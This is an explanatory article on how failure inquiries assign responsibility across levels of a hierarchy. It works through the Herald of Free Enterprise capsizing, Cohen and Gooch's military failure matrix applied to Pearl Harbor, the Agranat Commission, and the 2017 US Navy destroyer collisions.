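# How failure post-mortems assign responsibility across levels of an organisation's hierarchy

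## What does it mean to assign a failure to a level of an organisation?

A post-mortem is a structured account of why a failure happened, written by the organisation that failed or by outsiders. Armed forces, transport ministries, hospitals and software companies all produce them. A serious failure usually has dozens of contributing causes. Post-mortem writers tend to reduce these to a few basic errors and assign each one to a level of authority, such as the operator, the supervisor or the board. This choice affects who has to change, and sometimes who loses a job or a licence.

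The judge who led the British inquiry into the 1987 capsizing of a car ferry traced the failure from a sleeping crewman up to the company's directors.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover at 18:05 with its bow doors open, carrying about 459 passengers and a crew of 80. It passed the outer harbour wall at 18:24 and gathered speed. Water poured over the bow onto the main vehicle deck, and the ship capsized at about 18:28. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), the British government's summary page, puts the death toll at 193. The inquiry report, finished within months of the disaster, listed 188 confirmed deaths.

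The transport secretary ordered a formal investigation and appointed a judge, Mr Justice Sheen, to conduct it with four assessors. Sheen delivered his report on 24 July, and the minister made a statement to Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1987).

The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, had the job of closing the bow doors. He had opened them on arrival, worked on maintenance and cleaning until the bosun released him, and then fallen asleep in his cabin. He slept through the call to stations before departure. The bosun, Terence Ayling, was on the vehicle deck near the end of loading and could have closed the doors, but he told the inquiry that this had never been part of his duties.

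The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was in charge of loading the main vehicle deck. A July 1984 instruction required the loading officer to make sure the doors were secure when the ship left port, but officers had come to read it as a duty to check that somebody was at the controls. Sabel said he saw a man approaching, took him for the assistant bosun, and went up to the bridge, where company procedure called for an officer about 15 minutes before sailing. Sheen considered Sabel's failure the most immediate of all the faults behind the disaster.

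The master, Captain David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show their position. He relied on the company's standing orders, under which heads of department reported problems and the master took silence to mean the ship was ready for sea. Every master of the Herald worked this way. Sheen nevertheless held that Lewry had to accept personal responsibility for the loss of his ship, because he had taken it to sea with the doors open.

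There were also failures ashore. Company ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions, and managers who knew of some of these had not warned the other masters. On one of them, in October 1983, the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had also apparently fallen asleep. In June 1985 a captain of the Pride asked for indicator lights on the bridge, and several managers answered with jokes, one asking whether the captains needed a light to tell them if the crewman was awake and sober. In August 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge urged his staff to get ships away 15 minutes early and to put pressure on slow first officers. Sheen found that the directors of Townsend Car Ferries, which owned the ship, had not understood their responsibility for safe management and had never asked themselves what orders the safety of their ships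 required. He wrote that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness."

The formal finding named Lewry, Sabel and Stanley for serious negligence, and the company for fault.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

Ayling's case shows why cause and responsibility differ. If he had pressed the button, the ship would not have capsized, so in that limited sense his omission was as much a cause as Stanley's. Yet he does not appear in the formal finding, because the job was not his, although Sheen regretted that he took so narrow a view of his duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) separates an agent's causal responsibility for a harm from the blameworthiness that other people ascribe to the agent for causing it. In most contexts, "responsibility" covers both.

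The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) gives the usual two-part test of responsibility in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson distinguishes this from accountability, which means having to answer for the outcome or face sanctions for it. Blame is a judgement that someone deserves criticism, and it can be mild or severe for the same act. Legal liability is narrower still, since a court applies its own definitions and standard of proof. Sheen condemned the company in very harsh terms, but a later prosecution of it for manslaughter failed.

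Lewry's excuse was that he did not know the doors were open. Thompson wrote about governments, but his response to this kind of excuse fits the case closely. He argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's lapse without having foreseen that specific lapse, because some faults are common enough that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. A tired crewman sleeping through a call is one such fault. The argument applies more strongly to the managers than to Lewry, because some of them knew of earlier sailings with open doors. Lewry told the inquiry that if he had known of those sailings, he would have insisted on a positive report that the doors were closed.

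This leads to a distinction between responsibility for an act and responsibility for the conditions in which other people act, on which most of the later methods depend. The psychologist James Reason introduced terms for it in *Human Error* (1990), which includes the Herald among its case studies. An active failure is an act or omission by people in direct contact with the work that has an immediate effect. A latent condition (Reason at first wrote "latent failure") is a weakness that someone, usually a manager or designer, created earlier and that does harm only when it combines with other events. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as a series of layers, each with holes that let an accident through when they line up.

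On the Herald, the first layer was the man at the door controls, the second was the loading officer's check, and the third was the master's decision to sail. The first failed because Stanley was asleep. The other two should have made up for this, but the demand for an officer on the bridge drew the loading officer away from his check, and the master's decision had long since stopped being a real check because the rule was to treat silence as readiness. An indicator light would have added a fourth layer, but managers had not taken the request for one seriously. Reason's picture can mislead here because separate slices suggest separate holes, whereas on the Herald the pressure to leave early affected several layers at once.

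### Levels of authority

A level of authority is a layer of an organisation defined by what its members are allowed to decide. Job titles are a poor guide to someone's level because they vary between a navy, a ferry line and a software company. Five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What its members may decide | In the Herald case |
|---|---|---|
| Front line | How to carry out the task in hand | Assistant bosun |
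| Supervision | Who does the task, whether it is complete, whether work may go on | Chief officer, master |
| Senior management | Procedures, staffing, equipment, timetables | Marine superintendents, operations manager at Zeebrugge |
| Board | Priorities, budgets, who answers for safety | Directors of Townsend Car Ferries |
| Regulator | Rules that bind every company, inspection, licences | Department of Transport |

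The boundaries between levels are rough. Lewry supervised the crew, but he also took the ship out of harbour, so he committed an active failure while working under conditions that other people had set. In general, though, active failures cluster at the top of this table and latent conditions further down, so an inquiry that stops early will mostly find active failures.

### The problem of many hands

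An inquiry can trace nearly two hundred deaths to people at four or five levels of an organisation, each of whom contributed a little and most of whom meant no harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a decision or policy, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson was writing about the state, and he later extended the argument to complex organisations in general in *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

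Thompson rejects two simple answers. The hierarchical answer holds the person at the top responsible for everything below. Thompson observes that a political leader who announces that he "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often ends there. The collective answer holds the organisation itself responsible. Thompson does not object to fining or suing organisations, but he objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because then all its members are equally blameworthy or all are excused, whatever each of them did.

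In his report, Sheen carefully separated the contributions of those on board the ship. He also identified individual managers ashore and quoted their memoranda, but he concluded that everyone in management, from the directors to the junior superintendents, shared responsibility for the failure of management. This collective verdict does not distinguish a superintendent who dismissed the request for lights from a colleague who never saw it.

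Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to find gaps "in principle" in individual responsibility, mainly because of their method. Part of the trouble is that the same term is used for two situations, one in which nobody is responsible for the outcome and another in which several people are responsible for different features of it. The Herald looks much more like the second. Stanley is responsible for his absence, Sabel for not checking, and the directors for never having set up a system in which someone had to check. Thompson himself recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. He notes that nobody on a drilling rig may be responsible for the whole environmental harm of an oil spill, while identifiable people may well be responsible for skipping the usual precautions at the well.

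Thompson concedes that the harm will often exceed the sum of the shares of blame an inquiry apportions. He proposes shifting attention to the organisation's design and appointing particular people to monitor and correct it from then on. If they neglect that job, the next inquiry can hold them responsible. Looking back for the people who designed the organisation works less well, because knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it often lay with different people. The captain who asked for indicator lights, for example, knew of the defect but lacked the power to fix it.

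### Kinds of inquiry and their mandates

Inquiries have different purposes. A safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents. The British government set up the Marine Accident Investigation Branch for this purpose in 1989, partly as a result of the Herald case. Its regulations make prevention the sole objective and exclude the determination of liability. An accountability inquiry aims to establish who failed in a duty, and it may lead to sanctions. An internal review is commissioned by the organisation's managers and written mainly for them. Inquiries often mix these purposes, as Sheen's did by both looking for lessons and imposing punishment.

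The purposes can conflict, since a witness who fears prosecution has good reason to say little, so the order of proceedings matters. On 13 July 1987, the minister David Mitchell listed eleven formal investigations into shipping casualties over ten years (Hansard, 1987). One of them, concerning the fishing vessels Rotche and Stroma II, had to wait until the criminal case was over.

An inquiry's mandate sets which events, dates and people the inquiry may examine and judge. It limits how high the inquiry can reach, partly through the powers it grants. Sheen could suspend an officer's certificate, and he suspended Lewry's for one year and Sabel's for two. Stanley had no such certificate. The court had no comparable sanction against the company, which in Sheen's view bore the underlying fault, and he marked the court's disapproval by ordering Townsend Car Ferries to pay £350,000 towards the costs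 of the investigation. The heaviest personal penalties therefore fell at the level of supervision, although Sheen directed his strongest criticism higher up. The formal finding of fault stopped at the company and did not extend to the Department of Transport, whose minister had ordered the inquiry.

An inquiry asked to look forward can still find fault at higher levels of the hierarchy. President Obama asked the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill to recommend ways to prevent future spills. According to Thompson, its members found that they could not do this without examining past decisions, and they went on to fault both the companies' management and the regulator. The regulator had to promote offshore drilling as well as police it, which is a latent condition at the highest level in the table.

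An inquiry's membership can restrict it as much as its written terms do. The bipartisan commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairmen later explained that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Thompson concludes that such commissions succeed to the extent that they are independent and knowledgeable. Internal reviewers often know the work well but have little independence, because the people who set their terms may be the ones whose decisions they ought to examine.

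### Why inquiries group causes, and what they lose

Grouping causes is useful in practice because an organisation can act on four or five causes, provided that each has an owner and a remedy, but not on sixty. The Herald findings were compact enough to turn into rules. In Hansard (1990) Cecil Parkinson, then transport secretary, pointed to the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of statutory instruments that had followed from Sheen's recommendations. As a contrasting warning, Thompson cites the commission on the financial crisis that began in 2007. The majority blamed so many people and institutions that the minority protested: "When everything is important, nothing is." The minority then offered ten essential causes, but many were broad forces, such as a worldwide credit bubble, that no official could be told to fix.

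The first information lost when a post-mortem groups failures together is who committed each one. The 11 September commission put its findings under four failures, most prominently a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that a reformer can do little with this except, presumably, urge everyone to be more imaginative. The commission wrote that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so a reader could not tell which post needed new duties or better access. Even people with no interest in punishment need to know who decided what, and what else the decision-makers could realistically have done.

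Grouping causes also obscures how they combined. "Crew negligence and bad management" is a fair summary of the Herald disaster, but it leaves out the loading ramp at Zeebrugge, which did not suit the ship. The crew had to fill ballast tanks to lower the bow to the ramp, and the ship sailed with its bow still low, which made it easier for the sea to come in. Better discipline would not have altered the ramp, which was a matter for port engineers and naval architects.

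A summary can move the fault to another level. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported Sheen's best-known sentence as saying that the disease of sloppiness affected "the corporate management". Sheen had written "the body corporate", which means the whole company, including the crew.

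## How does a military failure matrix sort errors by level of command?

A table can group the causes of a failure while still showing who contributed what. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch use one to analyse defeats in war, focusing on competent armed forces that suffer disasters. Their failure matrix lists levels of command against the critical tasks that each level left undone.

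### What the method replaces

Cohen and Gooch begin by rejecting explanations that stop at a single cause. The most familiar is that the commander was at fault. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor Who Blundered*, for example, starts from the premise that someone blundered, then introduces four senior officers in trying to identify who. A psychological variant attributes failure to a flaw in the commander's temperament. Other writers blame the character of a whole institution, such as a rigid "military mind", or the culture of the society behind it.

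Neither type of explanation is much help in distinguishing between levels. A modern commander acts through staffs and units that he cannot supervise in person, so his temperament rarely explains why a warning was lost three levels below him. An institution's character applies equally to every level, and it changes too slowly to explain sudden recoveries. The American Eighth Army collapsed in Korea in late 1950 and was fighting well again a few months later under a new general, Matthew Ridgway. Cohen and Gooch accept that he made a difference.

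Cohen and Gooch took their alternative from the study of civilian accidents, especially the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small faults can combine into a large accident. Cohen and Gooch look for similar combinations in a military hierarchy.

### The three basic failures

A failure to learn is a failure to absorb lessons that were already available. *Military Misfortunes* gives the example of the American campaign against German submarines in 1942. The British had spent years working out how to protect convoys and hunt submarines. According to a 2016 blog review, the book credits the British success to an organisation that passed intelligence immediately to the units that needed it, rather than to new technology. The Americans took months to build a comparable organisation.

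A failure to anticipate is a failure to take reasonable precautions against a known hazard. This is a lower standard than requiring people to foresee the unknown. Israel's commanders in October 1973 knew that Egypt and Syria might attack, but they were too confident in their reading of Arab intentions.

A failure to adapt happens while events are under way. *The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings* (Hoffman, 2009) quotes the original definition of such failures as "an inability to handle the changing present". British troops landed at Suvla Bay, on the Gallipoli peninsula, in August 1915 against light resistance, but their generals did not push inland while the way was open.

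Cohen and Gooch call two failures together an aggregate failure and all three a catastrophic failure. They class the Eighth Army's defeat in Korea as aggregate, combining failures to learn and to anticipate, and the fall of France in 1940 as catastrophic. Reviewers sometimes use these terms loosely, and the 2016 review calls both cases catastrophic.

### The five steps, applied to Pearl Harbor

The three categories classify a defeat as a whole. To locate it in the hierarchy, the authors use a separate procedure, which Doughty, in a 1990 review of *Military Misfortunes*, sets out in five steps:

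1. State exactly what the failure was.
2. Identify the critical tasks that people left undone.
3. Examine what each level of the organisation contributed.
4. Enter the results in a matrix.
5. Trace the "pathway" of misfortune through the matrix, meaning the chain by which a lapse in one cell led to a lapse in another.

The book demonstrates the procedure on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. On 7 December 1941 carrier aircraft surprised the base and killed more than 2,400 Americans. Cohen and Gooch define the failure as "the absence of a stout defense". They ask why the forces on Oahu were not ready to fight back, which is a narrower question than why war came or why nobody predicted the target. They name three critical tasks: communicating the warning, setting an appropriate level of alert, and coordination.

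The official inquiries provide most of the information needed for the third step. Two officers shared the defence of Hawaii, and neither was the other's superior. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces, which had to protect the fleet while it was in port. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and the Navy was responsible for long-range reconnaissance.

On 27 November both services in Washington sent warnings to Hawaii. According to a review of Henry Clausen's *Pearl Harbor: Final Judgment*, the Navy told Kimmel to treat its dispatch as a "war warning", and the Army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. The Navy's message listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) says that Washington also did not pass on a decoded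 message telling Japanese agents in Hawaii to report exactly where ships lay in the harbour.

Short ordered the lowest of his three alert levels, which guarded against sabotage, and told Washington so the same day. Nobody there objected. Kimmel sent out no long-range air patrols around the islands. The Roberts Commission (1942), which President Roosevelt appointed within days of the attack, found that the two men had not conferred about what the warnings meant or what measures they called for. Navy officers assumed the Army's radar was fully manned, and Short assumed the Navy was running long-range patrols.

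The Navy and the Army each had a last chance to raise the alarm on the morning itself. At about 6:45 the destroyer Ward helped sink a submarine near the harbour entrance. The Ward's report reached the naval base at 7:12, and the base sent another destroyer to investigate but issued no alert. At about 7:02 an Army radar crew picked up a large flight of aircraft about 130 miles away. The lieutenant who took their call was at the information centre to learn how it worked, and he assumed the planes were American. The attack began at about 7:55.

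The matrix below uses Cohen and Gooch's three tasks as its columns. The rows, entries and ratings are reconstructed from official findings and do not reproduce the matrix in the book. "Critical" marks a lapse that, if corrected, would probably have put Oahu on a proper alert in time, and "serious" marks one that made things worse.

| Level of command | Communication of warning | Level of alert | Coordination |
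|---|---|---|---|
| President and civilian secretaries | No lapse entered | No lapse entered | **Serious:** leave Hawaii without a joint commander |
| Service chiefs and staffs in Washington | **Serious:** withhold the decoded request for ship positions | **Serious:** order precautions but specify no level of alert | **Critical:** do not check what Hawaii has done, although Short has told them |
| Kimmel and Short | **Serious:** do not ask Washington to clarify the warnings | **Critical:** guard against sabotage only (Short); fly no long-range patrols (Kimmel) | **Critical:** each assumes that the other service is keeping watch |
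| Duty officers and units on Oahu | **Serious:** raise no general alarm over the submarine | No lapse of their own: they follow the sabotage alert | **Serious:** nobody puts the submarine report and the radar contact together |

### How a pathway crosses levels

Someone who reads only the alert column will hold only Kimmel and Short responsible, because they set the alert. Following orders, ground crews parked aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them more easily, which made the aircraft easy targets from the air. The lowest level suffered the most damage as a result of a decision made at the level above.

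The errors in the coordination column involve higher levels of command. Roosevelt's government had left two services in Hawaii with no officer there who could give orders to both. This would have mattered less if Washington had supervised them closely. But according to the Department of Defense report, leaders in Washington assumed their warning had raised vigilance and did not look closely at what the commanders were doing, while the commanders relied on Washington to tell them in time if Hawaii became a target. Short had even reported an alert that was useless against an air attack. He took the lack of a reply as approval, much as the master of the Herald of Free Enterprise took silence to mean that his ship was ready for sea.

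The pathway starts with the lack of a joint commander, runs through Washington's failure to check, and reaches the two commanders, each relying on a watch that the other was not keeping. It then moves across to the alert column and down to a lieutenant who had no reason to think the planes were hostile. Cohen and Gooch concluded that the coordination pathway was the most important explanation of the disaster.

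Almost anyone along this route could have interrupted it by asking a question. ASCE's *Can Pearl Harbor teach lessons for the organizations and companies of today* (2018) quotes Edward Morgan, a lawyer on the staff of the later congressional inquiry, who wrote of the Washington dispatches that "in not one instance does it appear that a subordinate requested clarification."

The levels differed in how much time they had. On any of the ten days before the attack, Washington's staff officers could have read Short's reply and sent a one-line correction, and Kimmel and Short could have compared notes. The lieutenant, who took the radar report at about 7:20, had some 35 minutes. He could perhaps have got guns manned and a few fighters into the air, but he could not have changed the island-wide alert. On this reading, the people best placed to prevent the failure were the two commanders and the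 staffs immediately above them. The president and his secretaries had created a weakness, which Reason would call a latent condition, by leaving the two commanders without a common superior. This did not make the disaster inevitable, because the commanders could still have telephoned each other.

### How much depends on the person who fills it in

Doughty, who headed the history department at the US Military Academy, thought the method's main limitation was its first step, stating the failure. Historians have explained Pearl Harbor in many ways, and anyone who states the failure differently will find different critical tasks and a different pathway. This objection is sound, and it affects which level of command is blamed. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* calls the attack one of the worst intelligence failures in American history. An analyst who starts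 there will want columns for intercepting, decoding, interpreting and distributing messages. Most of the lapses will then fall in the Washington rows, and Kimmel and Short will appear mainly as people whom nobody told. In the U.S. Navy's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, Frank Knox, the Navy secretary, who flew to Hawaii within days of the attack, instead blamed its success on a lack of readiness in both services, which leads an analyst straight to the two commanders.

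The contents of the cells also depend on what the analyst is allowed to see and judge. A matrix based only on the Roberts Commission's findings would have an almost empty Washington row, because the commission held that the service chiefs had met their obligations. The Truman administration released the decoded Japanese messages for the congressional inquiry that opened in November 1945, according to NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The Navy Court of Inquiry of 1944 had a mandate to give an opinion on offences and serious blame within the naval service, so it could judge only the Navy's side of a failure that lay between two services.

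The columns overlap, too. Washington's silence about Short's reply could go under alert, because it left the wrong alert in force, and the withheld message about ship positions could go under coordination. Moving either entry changes which column looks worst. An analyst who calls coordination the main pathway should check that the column isn't just a list of everything that went wrong between two people.

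The three basic failures are even harder to distinguish. Pearl Harbor looks like a failure to anticipate, and arguably also a failure to learn, because British carrier aircraft had torpedoed Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940. The neglected reports on the morning of 7 December could count as a failure to adapt, which would make the case catastrophic. Doughty compares choosing between the three categories to making a pathologist choose between poor health, accident and suicide as causes of death. He points out that the matrix for the Korean case, supposedly a combination of two failures, has five "critical" failures, including excessive faith in air power and badly sited units.

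### Hindsight and the enemy

People who fill in a matrix already know the outcome, and psychologists have shown experimentally that this knowledge makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. In January 1941 the American service secretaries corresponded about a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and the letter ranked bombing from the air first among the dangers and torpedo planes second. The letter seems prophetic now, but *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes a growing expectation in Washington that autumn that Japan would first strike much nearer Japan, and a persistent belief that it was waiting to attack Siberia. The matrix has no place to record such misleading signals.

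The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period*, part of its 1944 report, shows how this can distort a judgement. A joint estimate by local commanders had ranked air attack first among the threats to Hawaii, while Kimmel testified that no intelligence had given him reason to expect one. The board treated these statements as contradictory, but both can be true, because the estimate concerned what Japan was able to do and the testimony concerned what Japan seemed about to do.

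One way to test the matrix is to ask which entries would still be lapses if the attack had never come. The withheld message looks damning mainly because the ships at Pearl Harbor turned out to be the target. Washington's failure to read Short's reply properly would have been a fault anyway, and so would two commanders each relying on a watch that the other was not keeping. Judging the coordination pathway a failure therefore depends less on hindsight than judging the warning pathway one, and this supports Cohen and Gooch's conclusion better than the number of entries in the column does.

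The matrix also has no row for the enemy. Japan sent six carriers across the North Pacific undetected and had adapted its torpedoes to run in a shallow harbour. An alert garrison would still have faced some 350 aircraft, and nobody can say how many ships it would have saved. Defining the failure as the absence of a stout defence partly solves this problem, because Japanese skill may explain much of the damage but not why the garrison was guarding against saboteurs. American misjudgement of that skill does belong in the matrix. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. military expected a Japanese attack in 1941* (2016), a review of a book by Steve Twomey, describes officers who were too quick to dismiss Japan's forces as second-rate.

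The missing circumstances matter more in Korea. Cohen and Gooch contrast the Eighth Army's collapse with the 1st Marine Division's orderly withdrawal from the Chosin Reservoir, and they attribute the Marines' success to their emphasis on basic skills. Doughty objects that the Marines were also fresh, close to full strength and within reach of a port, whereas months of heavy fighting had drained the Army units. He adds that Cohen and Gooch excuse the political leaders who had let the Army run down before the war. If he is right, responsibility extends higher up the hierarchy than they claim.

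### What the matrix adds to its categories

The book is not always consistent about whether the people in the matrix's rows are responsible. Its Gallipoli matrix starts the main pathways with the expedition's commander and the commanders of the operation, yet the chapter concludes that the failure lay in the organisation, not in individual shortcomings. Both can be true if the system of command shaped how those generals understood their job. But the matrix does not show how much freedom they had, because its cells record only what people failed to do, not what else they could realistically have done.

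Doughty's harshest complaint is that the matrices contribute little to the book's remedies. The book recommends open-minded officers, leaders who use judgement in applying doctrine, and active command, and he asks what these have to do with the matrices. He has a point about this general advice, but a single matrix can still lead to a specific remedy because each cell identifies both a post and a task. In 1946, the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack recommended unity of command at every military and naval outpost, which corresponds to the top entry in the coordination column.

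Historians disagree about causes whether or not they draw a table, and this is the best reply to his objection about the first step. With a matrix, a critic at least has to say which task, level or link is wrong. Cohen and Gooch never claimed to have found a universal cause of defeat, and they tell analysts to start from the particular organisation and the tasks it faced. Doughty treats this as an admission that casts doubt on their theory, but it is also a reason to rely more on the matrix than on the three categories.

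Some later writers have instead kept only the categories. Hoffman uses them to explain American setbacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. He lists many things that planners failed to anticipate, from the state of Iraq's infrastructure to the effects of dissolving its army, and attributes these failures jointly to civilian policymakers and a narrow military culture. Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war* cites the same categories in discussing the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. It describes how senior officers ignored reports from young soldiers, political and military leaders believed that Hamas was moderating, and battalions were transferred from the Gaza area to the West Bank. "Failure to anticipate" fits all of these. A matrix would put them in separate rows, and whoever drew it would have to show whether the leaders' belief had led to the transfers and to the neglect of the soldiers'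 reports.

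## How far up the chain of command do military inquiries go?

A failure matrix can show that officers at several levels contributed to a defeat, but not which of them should answer for it. Armed forces have a doctrine for deciding this. An American field manual stated that the commander "alone is responsible for everything his unit does or does not do." This sentence is quoted in legal papers from the 1971 court martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. But according to the papers, which Digital History reproduces, a commander is criminally responsible only if he knowingly takes part in his soldiers' crimes, or knowingly fails to stop them when he could.

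### What the doctrine claims

Command responsibility determines in advance who must answer for a failure. In Thompson's terms, it establishes the commander's accountability but leaves open his causal responsibility, which depends on what he did, what he knew and what he could have changed. A captain who is asleep in his cabin when a well-trained officer makes an inexplicable mistake is accountable for it under the doctrine, though he may have contributed almost nothing to it.

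The doctrine also gives no basis for deciding how far up the chain of command an inquiry should go. A destroyer belongs to a squadron, the squadron to a task force and the task force to a fleet, and the doctrine applies to the commander of each.

### The Agranat Commission

Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* describes a cabinet meeting on the night of 7 October 1973, the day after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. A minister asked why the army had called up the reserves so late, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, angrily asked him whether he wanted a commission of inquiry immediately. A week later she promised an orderly investigation in which "heads would not roll". At the end of the month she told newspaper editors that removing a few people would not solve the problem.

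Under public pressure, the government set up a commission on 21 November to examine the events leading up to the war. Chief Justice Shimon Agranat chaired it, and two of its five members were former chiefs of staff. It heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions over four months, according to a report from the time by the news agency JTA, *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*.

The commission's interim report of 1 April 1974 held the chief of staff, David Elazar, responsible for the army's lack of preparedness and recommended his dismissal. It also recommended removing the intelligence chief, Eliahu Zeira, his deputy and two lieutenant colonels, and suspending Shmuel Gonen, the southern commander, until the commission had investigated further. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* says that on 1 and 3 October 1973 a lieutenant in Southern Command gave one of the lieutenant colonels,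 David Gedalia, documents on Egypt's preparations for war. The documents were among the evidence that officers ignored because they assumed Egypt would not attack.

The commission treated ministers differently. JTA's *Agranat Recommendations Released* reported that it cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had acted on information from Elazar and Zeira. Jewish Virtual Library, however, says the commission refused to give an opinion on Dayan's responsibility because this was beyond its remit. Both accounts could be right if they concern different kinds of responsibility. The commission could find that Dayan was not personally at fault and still decline to say whether a minister must answer politically for his department. According to the Israel State Archives, ministers discussed the commission's failure to address ministerial responsibility.

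The commission excused Dayan, the minister, for relying on Zeira but did not excuse Elazar, the chief of staff, for doing the same, which is awkward. In testimony quoted in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Dayan said he had never heard an estimate that disputed the intelligence chief's. The distinction has some basis, because a chief of staff has the training and the staff to test an intelligence estimate and a civilian minister normally does not, but it applies less well to Dayan, who had been chief of staff himself.

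The final report, published in early 1975, covered the first three days of the war. The commission said its sole task was to investigate how the military had conducted the war, according to JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, and it assigned no responsibility at the political level. The report devoted four of its 42 published pages to Gonen's shortcomings. Gonen replied that he had held the post for only a few months and that his predecessor, Ariel Sharon, had neglected the command. If he was right, part of the fault was a latent condition he had inherited.

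Elazar resigned, and many Israelis saw him as a scapegoat. Among the ministers, Meir resigned about a week after the interim report, and her government fell. JTA's *Cabinet Ministers Studying Report by Agranat Committee* says that Dayan received most of the public criticism and left office, although the commission had absolved him.

### The Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain

In 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships. On 17 June the container ship ACX Crystal struck the side of the USS Fitzgerald off the Japanese coast, and seven of the destroyer's sailors died. On 21 August the USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten of its sailors died. Several bodies with different mandates investigated, and the US Navy alone produced three sets of findings.

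The first inquiries were command investigations, ordered by officers in the ships' own chain of command. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) summarises them. On the Fitzgerald, the watch teams had disregarded basic rules for keeping track of nearby ships, and the captain, his deputy and the senior enlisted sailor were absent when the crew needed their experience. On the McCain, the main causes were complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedures. The captain had rejected advice from three subordinates to post a larger watch team earlier. Nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the control console during a steering failure. This suggests a failure by whoever was supposed to train them, but the summary covers only failings aboard the ship.

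Admiral William Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, ordered a wider study. In the memorandum setting its mandate, quoted by the U.S. Navy at the time, he called the accidents "part of a disturbing trend", as two other warships in the region had already had accidents that year. For the resulting study, the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), a team of 34 led by Admiral Philip Davidson examined ten years of accidents along with training, scheduling and equipment. The review defined a causal factor as one whose correction would have prevented the accident, and a contributing factor as one whose correction might have.

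The team found poor seamanship and weak teamwork on all four ships, and serious faults at headquarters too. Many ships in Japan had gone to sea with expired training certificates. Headquarters required a plan to reduce the risk in each case, but almost all the plans gave lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy. No independent organisation checked the process. The ships kept completing their missions, and the people who sent them out took this as proof that their earlier decisions had been sound. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

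The Comprehensive Review also makes the McCain's captain look less careless. He had delayed posting the larger team so that his crew could rest, and he stayed on the bridge himself from 01:15 until after the collision at about 05:24. Three of the people on watch were on loan from another ship. The records listed two of them as qualified from the day they came aboard, although they had done nothing to requalify.

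A third Navy inquiry, the Strategic Readiness Review, reported to Richard Spencer, the civilian Navy secretary. Its team included retired admirals, junior officers and defence experts but no serving admirals, according to Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017). It concluded that Navy leaders had gradually accepted greater risk and relaxed safety standards to meet operational and budget demands, according to the U.S. Navy's testimony to Congress in January 2018.

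This conclusion placed responsibility higher up the chain of command than the others did, but it was vague about who was responsible. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* complained that the abstract language excused senior leaders by describing actions without saying who took them. The complaint is fair, because "Leaders accepted risk" identifies a level of command but no decision that a particular admiral could defend. Britain's Nimrod Review, into the loss of a military aircraft, did name senior officers.

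#### Why the safety board ranked the causes differently

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the Navy, investigated both collisions. Its rules exclude assigning fault or blame, but it does determine a "probable cause". NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and lists the bridge team's mistakes as contributing factors. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) instead gives the bridge team's failure to avoid the other ship as the probable cause and lists the Navy's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

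The facts of the two collisions explain much of the difference. The McCain's captain ordered his crew to split steering and speed control between two consoles. A sailor accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman mistakenly announced that it had failed. The crew then slowed only one of the two propellers, which turned the ship faster towards the tanker. PassageMaker, a boating magazine that reprinted the safety board's findings, lists a touch-screen design that made such errors more likely, written instructions that did not explain how to transfer control, and training that did not ensure the crew could do it. Pressing one override button would probably have prevented the collision. When a crew does not understand its controls, the people who designed and bought them and trained the crew are mainly responsible.

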